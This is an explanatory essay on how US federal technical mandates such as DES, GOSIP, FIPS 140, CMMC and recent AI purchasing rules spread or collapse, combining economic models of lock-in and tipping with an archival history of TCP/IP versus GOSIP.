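# When Government Technical Mandates Spread to Industry and When They Collapse

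## What a federal technical mandate is and how its fate is judged

A federal technical mandate is a requirement by the United States government to use a named technology, pass a named test, supply a document in a set format or follow a set of security practices. Most mandates bind only federal agencies and the companies that sell to them, but officials have often hoped that the wider market would follow, and sometimes it has. Banks with no federal obligation to use the Data Encryption Standard (DES) adopted it after the government published it in 1977 for its own agencies. From 1990, agencies had to buy products that supported the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), a set of network protocols, but they often left the protocols unused.

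### The instruments and whom they bind

A Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) is a technical standard for federal computer systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, writes each FIPS, and the Secretary of Commerce approves it. Under NIST's *Procedures for Developing FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standards) Publications*, the agency writes a FIPS only where no acceptable voluntary industry standard exists, and reviews each one at least every five years. Not every FIPS is mandatory, according to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, and none applies to national security systems. The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) indirectly extends the standards to government contractors and to state agencies that run federal programmes such as Medicaid. Everyone else may choose whether to adopt a FIPS.

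Under the Computer Security Act of 1987, the head of an agency could waive a mandatory FIPS, or officially permit departures from it. FISMA, which replaced that law in 2002, has no waiver provision, and NIST's *FIPS General Information* treats the waiver procedures still printed in several standards as void. A mandatory FIPS was therefore weaker in 1990 than in 2010, even if the wording was the same.

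A purchasing rule takes effect through contracts: an official has to include a clause, and a company that wants the business has to accept it. In early 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, drafted such a clause for AI. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require contracting officers to insert it in solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. The Department of Defense has a larger scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. Purchasing rules can change quickly. On July 13, 2026 the department suspended the phase of CMMC that relied on outside assessors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracting officers had to remove the requirement for outside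 assessment from solicitations and existing contracts, and could ask only for self-assessments. The underlying security duties stayed in the contracts.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues memoranda that bind agencies and affect companies only through what those agencies ask of them. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, sets terms for every large language model that an agency buys. It does not govern agencies' regulation of AI use outside government, and it lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. OMB can also use a new memorandum to end a requirement created by an earlier one, as it did in January 2026, when *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) ended a government-wide requirement that agencies collect attestations,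 which are software suppliers' signed statements that they follow secure development practices.

The federal government has a separate instrument for urgent security problems, the binding operational directive. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2014) describes it as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information from a known or reasonably suspected threat. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issues these directives, now through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A typical example is CISA's *BOD 19-02*, on repairing flaws in internet-facing systems. The directives cover civilian executive-branch agencies, and in 2020 CISA was tracking compliance at 99 of them. A CISA official told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that the agency publishes its directives and encourages all other organisations to treat them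 as best practice.

Conditions on grants and payments can apply to organisations that sell the government no technology. From 2011, for example, Medicare and Medicaid paid extra to hospitals and doctors who used certified electronic health records, but a hospital could refuse the money and keep its paper files.

Regulation leaves private firms no such choice. Updegrove (2007), in *The Role of Government in ICT Standardization*, called legislation the most decisive role a government can play in standards. For example, industry bodies write the standards for the thickness of house wiring, and local building codes turn them into law. In June 2026, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) called for new binding directives to agencies but only a voluntary framework for developers of the most advanced AI models. Under the framework,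 developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that part of it authorises mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, and points to a bill in Congress that would make evaluation before release compulsory. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic, an AI developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

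### What a mandate can require

Agencies complied with the mandates for DES, GOSIP and the programming language Ada by using the technology itself. A mandated test gives suppliers more freedom, because they can build a product however they like as long as it passes. A conformance test is the procedure that decides whether a product meets a standard. In a yearly vehicle inspection, for example, the mechanic checks brakes and exhaust against fixed limits, regardless of who made the car. The government runs a strict conformance test for encryption products under a standard called FIPS 140. Under NIST's guidance, encryption that has not passed validation counts as no protection, however good it is, and the data counts as plain text.

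Other mandates require a document or a practice. The software attestation was a document about practices, and CMMC is based on a security baseline, a minimum set of practices that every covered supplier must meet.

Most current AI proposals resemble mandates for tests, documents or practices. M-26-04 is mainly a documentation rule. It is meant to show that the models agencies buy are truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, user instructions, a channel for complaints, and "model, system, and/or data cards". A model card is a short, structured description of a model's purpose, data, test results and limits. The memorandum also advises agencies to make the relevant contract terms material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. As for practices, NIST has been adapting its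 general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, which would give agencies something close to a security baseline for AI.

Proposals for safety evaluations come closest to the conformance test. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for independent evaluators of frontier models, security around model weights (the learned numbers in a model), and government power to block dangerous deployments. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Evaluators would look at biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to speed up AI development. Under FIPS 140, laboratories check encryption products against a published standard, but under Anthropic's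 proposal, governments and industry would set standards for the evaluators as part of the same effort.

None of these proposals prescribes a model architecture or a training method, so FIPS 140, CMMC and the attestation form are closer precedents for AI policy than the famous GOSIP and Ada mandates.

### Diffusion, collapse and paper compliance

Diffusion is the voluntary adoption of a mandated technology by organisations that the mandate does not bind. It includes a bank choosing DES, but not a contractor installing it because a federal contract required it.

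A mandate collapses when it ends in law or in practice, whether because it is withdrawn, not enforced or widely evaded. It can remain in law long after it has ended in practice. The Escrowed Encryption Standard, the basis of the Clipper chip, would have let the government obtain the keys to encrypted calls. GCN (2015) reported that it "never caught on in the private sector", but it remained an official standard from February 1994 until October 2015.

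Paper compliance means meeting the letter of a mandate without using what it requires, as when an agency bought GOSIP software and never switched it on. The risk is greater when the government relies on organisations to report their own compliance. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), an audit for Congress, found that DHS checked agencies' self-reported actions for some directives but not others. Hickok (2026) raises a similar objection to M-26-04, which lets AI vendors evaluate themselves. OMB also cited paper compliance to justify ending the software attestations. Its memorandum, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), faulted a process that "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". This is one administration's judgment of its predecessor's rule, not a measurement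 of how suppliers behaved.

These outcomes need separate judgements because a mandate can achieve one without another. A 2015 directive gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws that DHS found by scanning their systems. GAO counted about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws fixed in time over four years, or roughly 70 per cent, with a peak of 87 per cent by 2017. DHS confirmed the repairs itself, so agencies did more than comply on paper. The directive would still have achieved much of its purpose even if no private company had ever copied the 30-day rule.

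The spread of a mandate does not prove that it is beneficial. An encryption standard with an undiscovered weakness does more damage as more companies adopt it. Even sound practices can do harm if the cost of proving compliance drives suppliers out of the market, and compliance figures do not count the suppliers that leave. When the Pentagon halted outside assessments under CMMC, it said in a memorandum that "prohibitive compliance costs" and a severe shortage of assessors were driving small businesses and new entrants out of defence contracts, according to SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026).

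### Three suspected causes

Explanations of failed mandates tend to blame lock-in, vendor resistance or fast technical change.

Lock-in is the state in which switching costs keep users with a technology even when something better exists. Many people stay with a bank they dislike because their salary and a dozen bills run through the account. Lock-in starts from an installed base, which is the equipment, code, skills and users already committed to a technology. If every lamp in a house takes the same type of bulb, the inventor of a better socket has to persuade people to replace their lamps. Network effects make switching harder still. A network effect is the gain each user gets from others using the same technology, which is why a messaging app is nearly useless until one's friends have it. Lock-in can help or hinder a mandate, depending on whether the installed base already fits what the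 government requires.

Vendor resistance is easiest to see while a rule is still in draft. After substantial industry pushback on its AI clause, GSA released a heavily revised version in June 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes. Even the title was narrowed, from the safeguarding of AI systems to the safeguarding of data within large language models. Resistance is easy to confuse with lack of demand. Updegrove's reasons why specifications unique to government often failed to spread mostly concern lack of demand. Private buyers watched costs more closely and did not need some of the features or such demanding performance.

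One objection to mandates is that when technology changes fast, officials fix a choice before anyone knows enough to make it well. *The Government at the Standards Bazaar* (Baird 2007) argues that the risk of government failure is greatest where a market is young and dynamic. Baird wrote the article while consulting for Microsoft, which had an obvious stake in the question, but case histories can test the claim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has applied much the same reasoning to AI. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and that early legislation would probably have produced pointless compliance work. His company now asks for mandatory testing, so his objection was to the timing.

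These causes do not explain every case. The software attestation rule ended a year after a change of president, and an earlier executive order on AI safety ended on the new president's first day in office, although the Congressional Research Service finds that the June 2026 order echoes some of its tasks. A fourth possible cause, the shortage of qualified assessors that hampered CMMC, has little to do with technology.

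### The selection problem

The mandates that people have studied closely are not a random sample of all mandates. NIST's *Withdrawn FIPS Listed by Number*, last updated in December 2016, includes every FIPS number from 1 to 196 except 140, 180 and 186, which all deal with cryptography. The list includes DES, Ada, the Clipper standard and the successor to GOSIP. It also includes standards whose fates few historians are likely to investigate, such as those for rectangular holes in punched cards, take-up reels for perforated tape and a form for writing out COBOL programs.

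The 193 standards withdrawn, out of 196, include some that had succeeded. The standards for Ada and for the programming language C were withdrawn on the same day, February 25, 2000, although C was in use almost everywhere and Ada was not. NIST's *Announcing Approval of Withdrawal of Thirty-Three Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) Publications* (2000) said of the whole batch that they were obsolete or had not been updated to match current industry standards. NIST's *Approval of Withdrawal of Sixteen Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) Publications* (1998) had used nearly identical words when it withdrew FORTRAN and the successor to GOSIP. The standards for the database language SQL and the local network technology Ethernet were also withdrawn, though both technologies had plainly succeeded. Since 1995 a federal law has directed agencies to use standards from voluntary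 industry bodies, and NIST saw no further need to mandate duplicates of them.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Many of the withdrawn FIPS had adopted an industry standard for federal use. The standard for C dates from 1991, when programmers had been using the language for years, so its popularity is weak evidence of a mandate's power. Baird excludes such cases by reserving the term "government-mandated standards" for those that the market has not already developed or approved. The government's record looks worse under that definition, which leaves out the easy successes, than under a broader one, which gives the government some of the credit that belongs to industry.

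Publicity skews the sample further. A public fight like the one over the Clipper chip produces hearings, press coverage and memoirs, while a standard that agencies quietly followed for fifteen years may appear only as a line in a table. The well-documented cases can show how a mandate spread or failed, but they are a poor guide to how often either happens.

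## What economic theory predicts about mandated standards

Economists have modelled the choice between incompatible technologies since the early 1980s. These models usually represent a government mandate as a block of purchases that goes to one technology regardless of what other buyers choose. They deal mainly with network effects, so they fit mandates for protocols and formats, which users must share, better than mandates for tests or security practices.

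### Waiting for others to move

In 1985 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether an industry could get stuck with a standard that every firm wanted to leave. In their model, firms decide in turn whether to switch, and each gains more if the others switch too. If all the firms prefer the new standard and know that the others do, they all switch, because the last firm will follow the rest, the firm before it can count on that, and so on back to the first. But they may not switch if they are unsure of one another's preferences. A firm that mildly favours the change will switch after others do but won't go first. If every firm is in that position, none of them switches, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia.

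New buyers can also make the opposite mistake, rushing to a new technology and leaving owners of the old one with a shrinking network. Greenstein (1994), in *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors*, repeats Farrell's point that people who ignore an incompatible new computer system, unlike those who ignore a better mousetrap, lose some of the benefit of their old one when others buy the new one. Farrell called this harm the stranding externality. A mandate that tips a market causes the same harm, which must be subtracted from its benefits.

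Firms can fail to coordinate on a standard even when they all want it and know that the others do too. *Adoption of standards under uncertainty* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2005) models firms that choose target dates for complying but cannot hit them exactly. A firm that finishes early pays a waiting cost, c, per period until the last firm is ready, then earns a benefit, d, per period. Its "support ratio" is c/(c + d). If firms are patient, the standard can succeed without outside help only when all the firms' support ratios sum to less than one.

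Suppose ten firms each lose 1 a month while waiting and gain 8 a month afterwards. Each firm's support ratio is 1/9, for a total of about 1.11, and the standard fails even if the delays are tiny, because each firm has too much reason to avoid being early. If a government paid half the waiting cost, the total would fall to 0.59 and the standard could survive. A fixed deadline might also work, though waivers and postponements would bring back the uncertainty. The problem largely disappears when firms can see each other comply and follow quickly, so it matters most for standards that take a long time to build into products.

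### How an early lead becomes permanent

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur looked at markets where buyers arrive one at a time. Some prefer technology A and some prefer B, but all of them also value the number of people already using the one they choose. At first the gap between A and B changes at random. Once one technology is far enough ahead, even buyers who prefer the other choose the leader, and the gap never closes. Arthur showed that the accidents behind the early lead do not always average out as the market grows.

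*Standards battles and public policy*, by Cabral and Kretschmer, models buyers choosing between two technologies. Each buyer values their favourite at 1 more than its rival, and each existing user of a technology adds w to its value. If w is 0.1, a lead of just over ten users outweighs any buyer's preference. The paper calls a technology better if more than half of buyers favour it. If 55% do and a lead of ten settles the contest, the formulas imply that the better technology wins about 88% of the time. The worse one wins the other 12% because its supporters happened to come early. If network effects are strong enough for a lead of five to settle the contest, the worse technology wins 27% of the time.

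A government purchase can be one of these accidents. In the late 1950s, about a dozen nuclear reactor designs were competing, and none was clearly superior. The US Navy picked light water reactors for its submarines. Cabral and Kretschmer recount that by the time a civilian market for nuclear power emerged, the industry had already locked in to light water, so the Navy had in effect chosen the design for electricity companies too. The economic historian Robin Cowan reports that experts considered light water inferior to other designs.

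### When a government should act, and for which side

The economic historian Paul David summed up the policymaker's situation in the title of a 1986 working paper, *Narrow Windows, Blind Giants, and Angry Orphans*. The window is the short period before a lead becomes decisive, when a modest purchase or subsidy can still change the outcome. The giant is the government, which has the most influence during that period but knows the least. The orphans are the users left with equipment that the market no longer supports after a wrong choice.

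David's advice was to "try to delay the market from committing". However, in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, he describes a trade-off between the fairly certain gains from wide use of a standard today and the chance of a better one later. If the government waits, the market may settle on a standard anyway, possibly a poor one, but acting early can remove the incentive to develop alternatives.

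Cabral and Kretschmer worked out what a government should do under these conditions. In their model, the policymaker can direct a series of purchases to either technology, through subsidies or as a large customer. The policymaker knows that one technology is better but has only sales so far as evidence of which. Neither technology has an owner promoting it, and buyers consider only the current size of each network.

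An impatient policymaker, who cares only about current users, should support the leading technology, because adding a user to the larger network benefits more people. A patient one, who cares about future users, should support the lagging technology with just enough purchases to halve the lead. If the leader is six users ahead, the next three purchases should go to its rival. This prolongs the contest, which gives the better technology time to recover if the leader is ahead only by luck. The leader is probably ahead because it is better, in which case it will probably still win. A patient policymaker who can intervene only once should do so just before lock-in, when sales have revealed the most about which technology is better. For policymakers between these extremes, the best policy may be to do nothing.

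In the earlier example, where 55% of buyers favour the better technology and a lead of ten is decisive, a market left alone picks it 88% of the time. Halving a lead of six raises the figure to 90%, and waiting to halve the lead until it is about to become decisive raises it to 93%. Making the leader compulsory when it is six ahead lowers the figure to 77%. In this case, a premature mandate reduces the chance of getting the better technology by more than the best possible intervention increases it.

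A policymaker's patience depends partly on how long the technology will last. Cabral and Kretschmer contrast colour television, which was likely to serve generations of buyers, with digital audio tape, which was not. An AI evaluation written for one generation of models is more like digital audio tape, while a format for reporting incidents could last much longer.

European authorities mandated a standard early for second-generation mobile networks, while American regulators left the choice to the market. Mobile phones spread faster in Europe at first, and customers could use them across networks more easily. These advantages later faded, and the competing third-generation standards were both based on CDMA, a technology that had survived the contest in the United States. The American approach may therefore have been better for later users.

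### A worked example of tipping

Suppose an old technology is worth 10 to a user alone and a new one is worth 14. Each also gives its users a benefit of 10 times the share of all users who are on it. If a buyer expects a share s to be on the new technology, the new one is worth 14 + 10s and the old one 10 + 10(1 − s). The buyer switches only if

14 + 10s > 10 + 10(1 − s), which means s > 0.3.

If the whole market moved, each user would get 24 instead of 20. But a buyer who expects to move alone expects only 14, and so stays.

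A government that makes 10% of purchases cannot move this market to the new technology by itself. Private buyers who expect only government agencies to switch compare a payoff of 15 from the new technology with 19 from the old, and keep the old. If the government makes 35% of purchases, the payoffs are 17.5 and 16.5, so private buyers switch, and each switch makes the new technology more attractive to the remaining buyers. The outcome depends on the government's share of the market, which can shrink even as its spending grows. This happened to the Pentagon in the software market while it required Ada.

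A government that mandates a standard in its purchases moves users to it gradually. If equipment lasts four years and owners replace a quarter of it each year, a government with 35% of purchases moves less than 9% of users to the standard after one year and passes 30% only in the fourth. Private buyers may adopt the standard sooner if they are confident that the government will keep the mandate, but they have less reason to if they expect waivers or a repeal. If agencies comply only on paper and leave a third of what they buy unused, 35% of purchases produces only 23% of users, which is too few to tip the market.

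A gateway changes the sum. David and his co-author Julie Ann Bunn, whose definition Berg quotes, used the term for technology that connects components which would otherwise remain isolated, such as a program that translates between two file formats. If a gateway carries a fraction k of the network benefit across in both directions, the advantage of the new technology becomes

4 + 10(1 − k)(2s − 1).

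Without a gateway, k is 0 and the threshold is still 30%. At k = 0.5 it falls to 10%. At k = 0.6 the advantage is 8s, which is positive for any s above zero, so even a government with a tiny share could start the move. Subsidising a gateway may therefore be cheaper than ordering agencies to buy more, and it leaves fewer users stranded.

But a gateway helps a mandate only if the mandated technology is good, and it makes a bad technology harder to impose. Suppose the new technology is worth 4 less than the old one. Without a gateway, the government could tip the market by moving more than 70% of users to the new technology. With a gateway at k = 0.6, it would have to move every user.

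Vendors may oppose gateways, the converters that make incompatible products work together. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, note that converters spare everyone the full cost of switching, but they also describe how Nintendo used intellectual property in an encryption chip to stop Atari's machines from playing its games. Greenstein explains that the seller with the larger network has a motive to resist compatibility because it gains few customers and exposes many of its own to competition. This theory predicts that the market leader will resist a compatibility mandate most and its smaller rivals will resist it least.

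### Whether harmful lock-in is common

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that history affects which technology wins, but doubt that it often leaves society with a bad one. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, in which outcomes depend on earlier events. In the first degree, an early choice persists but does no harm, such as which side of the road a country drives on. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, people had the information and the means to reach a better outcome at a worthwhile cost, but didn't. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the third degree is a market failure that policy could have corrected, and that convincing examples are rare.

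Liebowitz and Margolis's best-known dispute with David was over the QWERTY keyboard. David had used it as an example of an inferior standard that survived because typists, typing schools and manufacturers had all committed to it. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence that the main alternative, the Dvorak layout, was any better. They also argued that markets usually switch to the best available technology when the gains exceed the cost, because somebody can profit from arranging the switch.

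In the tipping example, the first buyer of the new technology loses 6 by adopting it alone, and the loss falls to zero as the share of users approaches 30%. A seller could compensate these early buyers at an average of 3 each, or 0.9 for every user in the market. Each user eventually gains 4, so a company that owned the technology could recover the money through later prices. An open protocol has no owner to make that investment, so the argument for a government purchase is stronger for technologies that nobody owns than for a vendor's product.

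David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that the sceptics had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Standard theory gives no reason to expect an efficient result where network effects are strong, so anyone who claims the market chose well should have to show it. He also considered some of their tests circular. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists would not adopt a better keyboard if one existed. David argued that a company's decision to keep QWERTY shows only that switching is unprofitable for that company today, when so many typists already use QWERTY, not whether society would have done better with another layout from the start. He added that path dependence can be important even where the outcome is efficient.

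David is right that network effects remove the presumption that the market has chosen well, but they do not create a presumption that officials would choose better. Before a government displaces an established technology, it needs evidence that the replacement will be worth more, which is close to the standard that Liebowitz and Margolis set for third-degree path dependence. Clean historical tests of their dispute with David are rare. Farrell and Simcoe note that the ideal experiment would give an early lead at random to one of two technologies of clearly different quality, though the contest between the TCP/IP and OSI network protocols offers a partial substitute. Researchers can also interpret the existing cases differently. Cabral and Kretschmer cite pest control as an industry that a temporary government programme moved permanently to the better method, while David lists farming's heavy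 use of pesticides among the bad outcomes.

### Mandating a result or a method

A design standard prescribes a method, such as a particular protocol or type of lock, while a performance standard prescribes a result, such as how long the lock must resist a drill. Because a performance standard leaves the method to suppliers, it suits a government that does not know which technology is best. Suppliers can also change methods without waiting for officials to rewrite the rule.

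Compatibility is harder to obtain this way. Suppose the government in the tipping example requires only that a product be worth at least 14 to a user even if no one else has it, and its 35% of purchases splits evenly between two incompatible products. Each product has 17.5% of users and is worth 15.75 to a private buyer. The old technology has 65% of users and is worth 16.5, so private buyers stay with it. The same purchases would have tipped the market if the government had named one product or required both to use a common interface. Specifying only the interface is often a sensible compromise, because officials then choose only the part that has to match.

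Many standards have little to do with compatibility. *The Economics of Standardization* (Swann 2010), a report for the British government, lists eight purposes, including measurement, quality, and health and safety. In surveys it cites, innovative firms found standards a useful source of information. Many firms also said that regulations constrained their innovation, though not necessarily enough to prevent it, and the two effects tended to occur together. So rapid technical change does not by itself make a mandate harmful. A safety limit may remain effective as methods change, as long as the test still measures the relevant hazard.

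One AI developer gains little when another passes the same safety evaluation, so a large federal share of purchases would not create the kind of tipping described above. Private uptake would depend more on whether customers, insurers or investors wanted the results. These groups could compare models only if testers used a common method, so an AI evaluation may need to specify in detail how testers measure safety while leaving developers free to choose how they achieve it.

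### What the models leave out

The models assume that buyers use what they purchase and that people obey rules. In practice, agencies can obtain waivers, and inspectors may never check compliance. Greenstein argues that the models also overstate lock-in, because standards keep changing and some parts of them are easier to change than others. An industry may therefore be able to repair a protocol that it cannot abandon.

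The model also leaves out trust. If private buyers suspect a hidden weakness in the new technology and value it at 9 instead of 14, the threshold rises from 30% to 55%. Even if everyone adopted the technology, it would give them only 19, so by their own valuation they would be right to refuse it. A larger government order would not address their suspicion, but an independent examination of the technology might.

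Testing also adds a cost that is mostly fixed for each product. A $200,000 certificate adds $20 to the price per unit for a supplier that sells 10,000 units, and $2,000 for one that sells 100, so small suppliers may leave before the standard can spread. In the tipping example, a testing cost equivalent to 2 per user raises the threshold to 40%, and a government with 35% of purchases can no longer tip the market.

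Case histories can provide evidence against all these theories if they cover enough time. The economist Edwin Mansfield, whom David cites, studied 12 new production processes in four American industries and found that nine took ten years or more to spread through the major firms alone. Slow uptake in the first few years of a mandate is therefore weak evidence of lock-in. Excess inertia would be less plausible if users often left an established technology for a better, incompatible one without help from a sponsor, large customer or gateway. Arthur's account would be less plausible if technologies with a long early lead regularly lost to better rivals. The tipping model would be less plausible if governments with a large share of a market actually used a superior technology for years and private buyers still did not follow. If mandates for tests and documents spread and collapse in the same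 pattern as mandates for protocols, network effects are probably not the main cause of either.

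## Network protocols: the archival record of TCP/IP and GOSIP

A network protocol is a set of rules that computers follow to exchange data. In the early 1980s IBM, Digital and other manufacturers each had their own, and machines of different makes usually could not communicate. The federal government backed two remedies. The Defense Department required TCP/IP on its research network from January 1983, and TCP/IP later became the protocol of the internet. The Commerce Department required agencies to buy products based on a rival international design, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), from August 1990, but dropped the requirement in 1995. The two mandates make an unusually close comparison because they had the same purpose, though the Defense Department required sites on its network to use TCP/IP, while the Commerce Department did not require agencies to use the OSI products they bought.

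### A condition of staying connected

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had since 1969 run the ARPANET, a network linking universities and research centres. The ARPANET's original protocol could not connect to other networks, so in 1973 Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf began designing one that could. In the finished design, the Internet Protocol (IP) routes packets of data between networks, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) makes delivery reliable. The Defense Department adopted TCP/IP as a standard in 1980.

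The ARPANET switched to TCP/IP on January 1, 1983. *The Battle Between Standards* (Maathuis and Smit) describes a "flag-day" on which every connected computer had to convert at once or fall back on improvised ways of communicating. The network's users had planned the change for several years, and it went surprisingly smoothly, though buttons appeared reading "I survived the TCP/IP transition". *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) explains that DARPA stopped supporting the old protocol, so contractors had to switch if they wanted to stay connected. DARPA therefore did not need inspectors to check that contractors were using their TCP/IP software.

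The government also paid for much of the work. DARPA funded the addition of TCP/IP to Berkeley Unix, an operating system that many universities used, and Sun Microsystems included the code in its own system. In 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF) began requiring universities that took its money for an internet connection to use TCP/IP and give access to all qualified users. NSF then paid for a national backbone to link the regional networks it had funded.

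*Data Communications Strategy*, a NIST report (Mulvenna and Boland, 1996), lists four main causes of TCP/IP's growth: DARPA's research funding, Berkeley Unix, Sun's adoption and the NSF network. It says the 1983 order accelerated the transition but leaves it off the list. That seems fair, since the order covered only DARPA's research networks, while the software and the NSF money reached many more users. By 1989 networks in France, Germany, Italy and several other European countries had connected to the NSF network, although no American mandate bound them.

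### A compulsory purchase

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on OSI in 1977. Its standards offered so many options that two conforming products could still fail to work together. A profile solves this by fixing one set of options for everyone. History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action* records that representatives of 19 government organisations first met in September 1986 to write such a profile for federal buyers. The Commerce Department published the result, GOSIP, as FIPS 146 in August 1988, and it became compulsory in federal purchases two years later. The first version covered email, file transfer and the network connections they ran on.

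The Defense Department helped to write GOSIP even though it already had TCP/IP. The National Research Council had advised it in 1985 to move gradually to OSI. In a memorandum of July 1987, Assistant Secretary of Defense Donald Latham called the OSI protocols experimental but set out a timetable for adopting them. They would become a standard equal to TCP/IP once GOSIP was a FIPS, and the only mandatory one two years later. The department was planning to replace its own successful mandate when OSI products were hardly closer to market than in 1985.

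The Corporation for Open Systems had the same supply problem. It was a non-profit, announced in 1986, whose job was to develop tests for OSI products and help bring them to market. In June 1987 the trade magazine *Data Communications* reported that it had chosen TCP/IP for its own internal network, because Sun did not yet support OSI. "I realize it may look bad, but we do plan to migrate," one of the corporation's researchers told the magazine. The choice shows that a buyer with every reason to prefer OSI could not get it for the computers it wanted, though it is little evidence of which design was better.

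### How an agency could comply without switching

GOSIP never became exclusive in the way Latham had planned. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) applied "when acquiring" products that did what GOSIP's protocols did, so if an agency wanted email and file transfer for a new office in 1991, its contracting officer had to cite GOSIP in the request for bids. The same request could also ask for TCP/IP, because the standard let agencies buy other protocols "for the indefinite future". Once the vendor delivered both, the agency had met its whole obligation, and its staff could install TCP/IP, which their colleagues elsewhere were already using, and leave the OSI software unused.

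Cerf, by then at the Internet Activities Board, and Kevin Mills of NIST set out the official reading of the rule in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (1990). They described GOSIP as a purchasing rule that did not exclude other protocols, require agencies to switch, or rely on NIST for enforcement.

Agencies could sometimes avoid even buying GOSIP products. According to the NIST users' guide, GOSIP did not apply to existing contracts or when an agency added a few machines to an older network. A "major upgrade" did trigger the rule, but each agency decided what counted as major. Agency heads could also grant waivers where compliance would harm the agency's mission or impose a large cost that savings elsewhere in government did not offset. Agencies would have to "police" themselves. The two sanctions the guide mentioned, a possible loss of funding and a protest from a bidder, depended on whether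 the agency had asked for GOSIP products, not on whether anyone used them. Any mandate that ends at delivery leaves use unchecked in this way, including one that requires an agency only to collect a document.

There was a case for writing the rule this way. One of GOSIP's stated aims was to stimulate commercial OSI products, and guaranteed orders do that even if the customer never uses the product. Requiring agencies to use OSI in 1990 would have forced them to run their daily work on new and little-tested software. Measured only by supply, the rule had some success. NIST's register devoted more than 80 pages to products that had passed GOSIP conformance tests.

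Nobody seems to have counted how much of this software went unused. In autumn 1994, Tech Monitor reported observers' view that most OSI technology bought under government requirements "was simply left in its wrapping". The report names no observers and gives no figures, so it is better evidence of what the industry believed than of how much compliance was only on paper. *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (Bradner, 1994) indirectly supports the observers' view, reporting that the government convened a review because the use of other protocols, above all TCP/IP, had kept growing despite the mandate. Bradner helped to run the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops TCP/IP standards, and welcomed the review's findings.

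### The 1994 panel and the end of the requirement

NIST set up the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel in September 1993 at OMB's request. Its nine members came from federal agencies, including NSF and NASA, which ran large TCP/IP networks. It met eight times in three months and published a draft in January 1994. According to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994), the panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs. It advised agencies to choose protocols according to their existing equipment, costs, available products, their need to communicate with others, and each protocol's status as a standard. It also wanted the government to treat IETF standards as equal to those of ISO.

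Milo Medin, a panel member who helped manage NASA's science network, summarised the public response in slides for an IETF meeting in March 1994. The panel had received 81 comments. American organisations favoured its draft by two to one, but comments from abroad were three to one against it, and most standards organisations strongly opposed it. Only a few federal agencies commented, although the mandate bound them. Medin was hardly neutral, and told the audience that the battle had "in reality" ended long before. His slides also included a proposal to hold agencies accountable for "end effects, not check off items", a direct criticism of a rule that agencies could satisfy just by buying compliant products.

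In September 1994, NIST proposed dropping the mandate. Medin (1994), in *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*, pointed out that the draft changed the standard's scope "from acquisition only to acquisition and use". The draft would have encouraged agencies to "acquire and use" open standards wherever possible. The final version, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995), issued that May, dropped this wording. It removed the duty to specify GOSIP and said only that agencies should use open standards "when acquiring" network products. Agencies no longer had to buy OSI products, and the standard neither required nor recommended any particular replacement.

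### Installed base, quality or slow committees

One explanation for the outcome is that TCP/IP was established before OSI. In the message *OSI*, Chiappa (2013), an engineer who took part in these events, calls TCP/IP's head start "really a Big Deal" because of network effects. In a February 1994 comparison of the two designs, which Maathuis and Smit quote, NIST similarly suggested that the outcome might have been quite different if competitively priced OSI products had been widely available before TCP/IP became entrenched.

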